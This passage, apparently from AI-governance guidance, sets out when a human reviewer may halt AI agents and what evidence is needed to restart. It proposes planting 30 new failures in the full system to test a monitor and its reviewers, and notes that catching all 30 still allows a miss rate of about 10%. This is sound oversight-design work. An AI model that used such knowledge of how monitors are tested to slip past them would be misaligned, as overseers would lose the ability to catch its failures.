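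The reviewer on duty should have the authority to order a halt without waiting for the results of 100 planted items or first proving that the agent is at fault. Restarting needs stronger evidence than stopping. Before the agents resume that kind of action, the company should find out why the failure got through, fix the cause, and then plant 30 new failures of the same kind in the full system. If the monitor and reviewers together stop all 30 in time, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. If that rate would be intolerable, the agents should not resume those actions until the company has a safeguard that does not depend on somebody noticing the failure.
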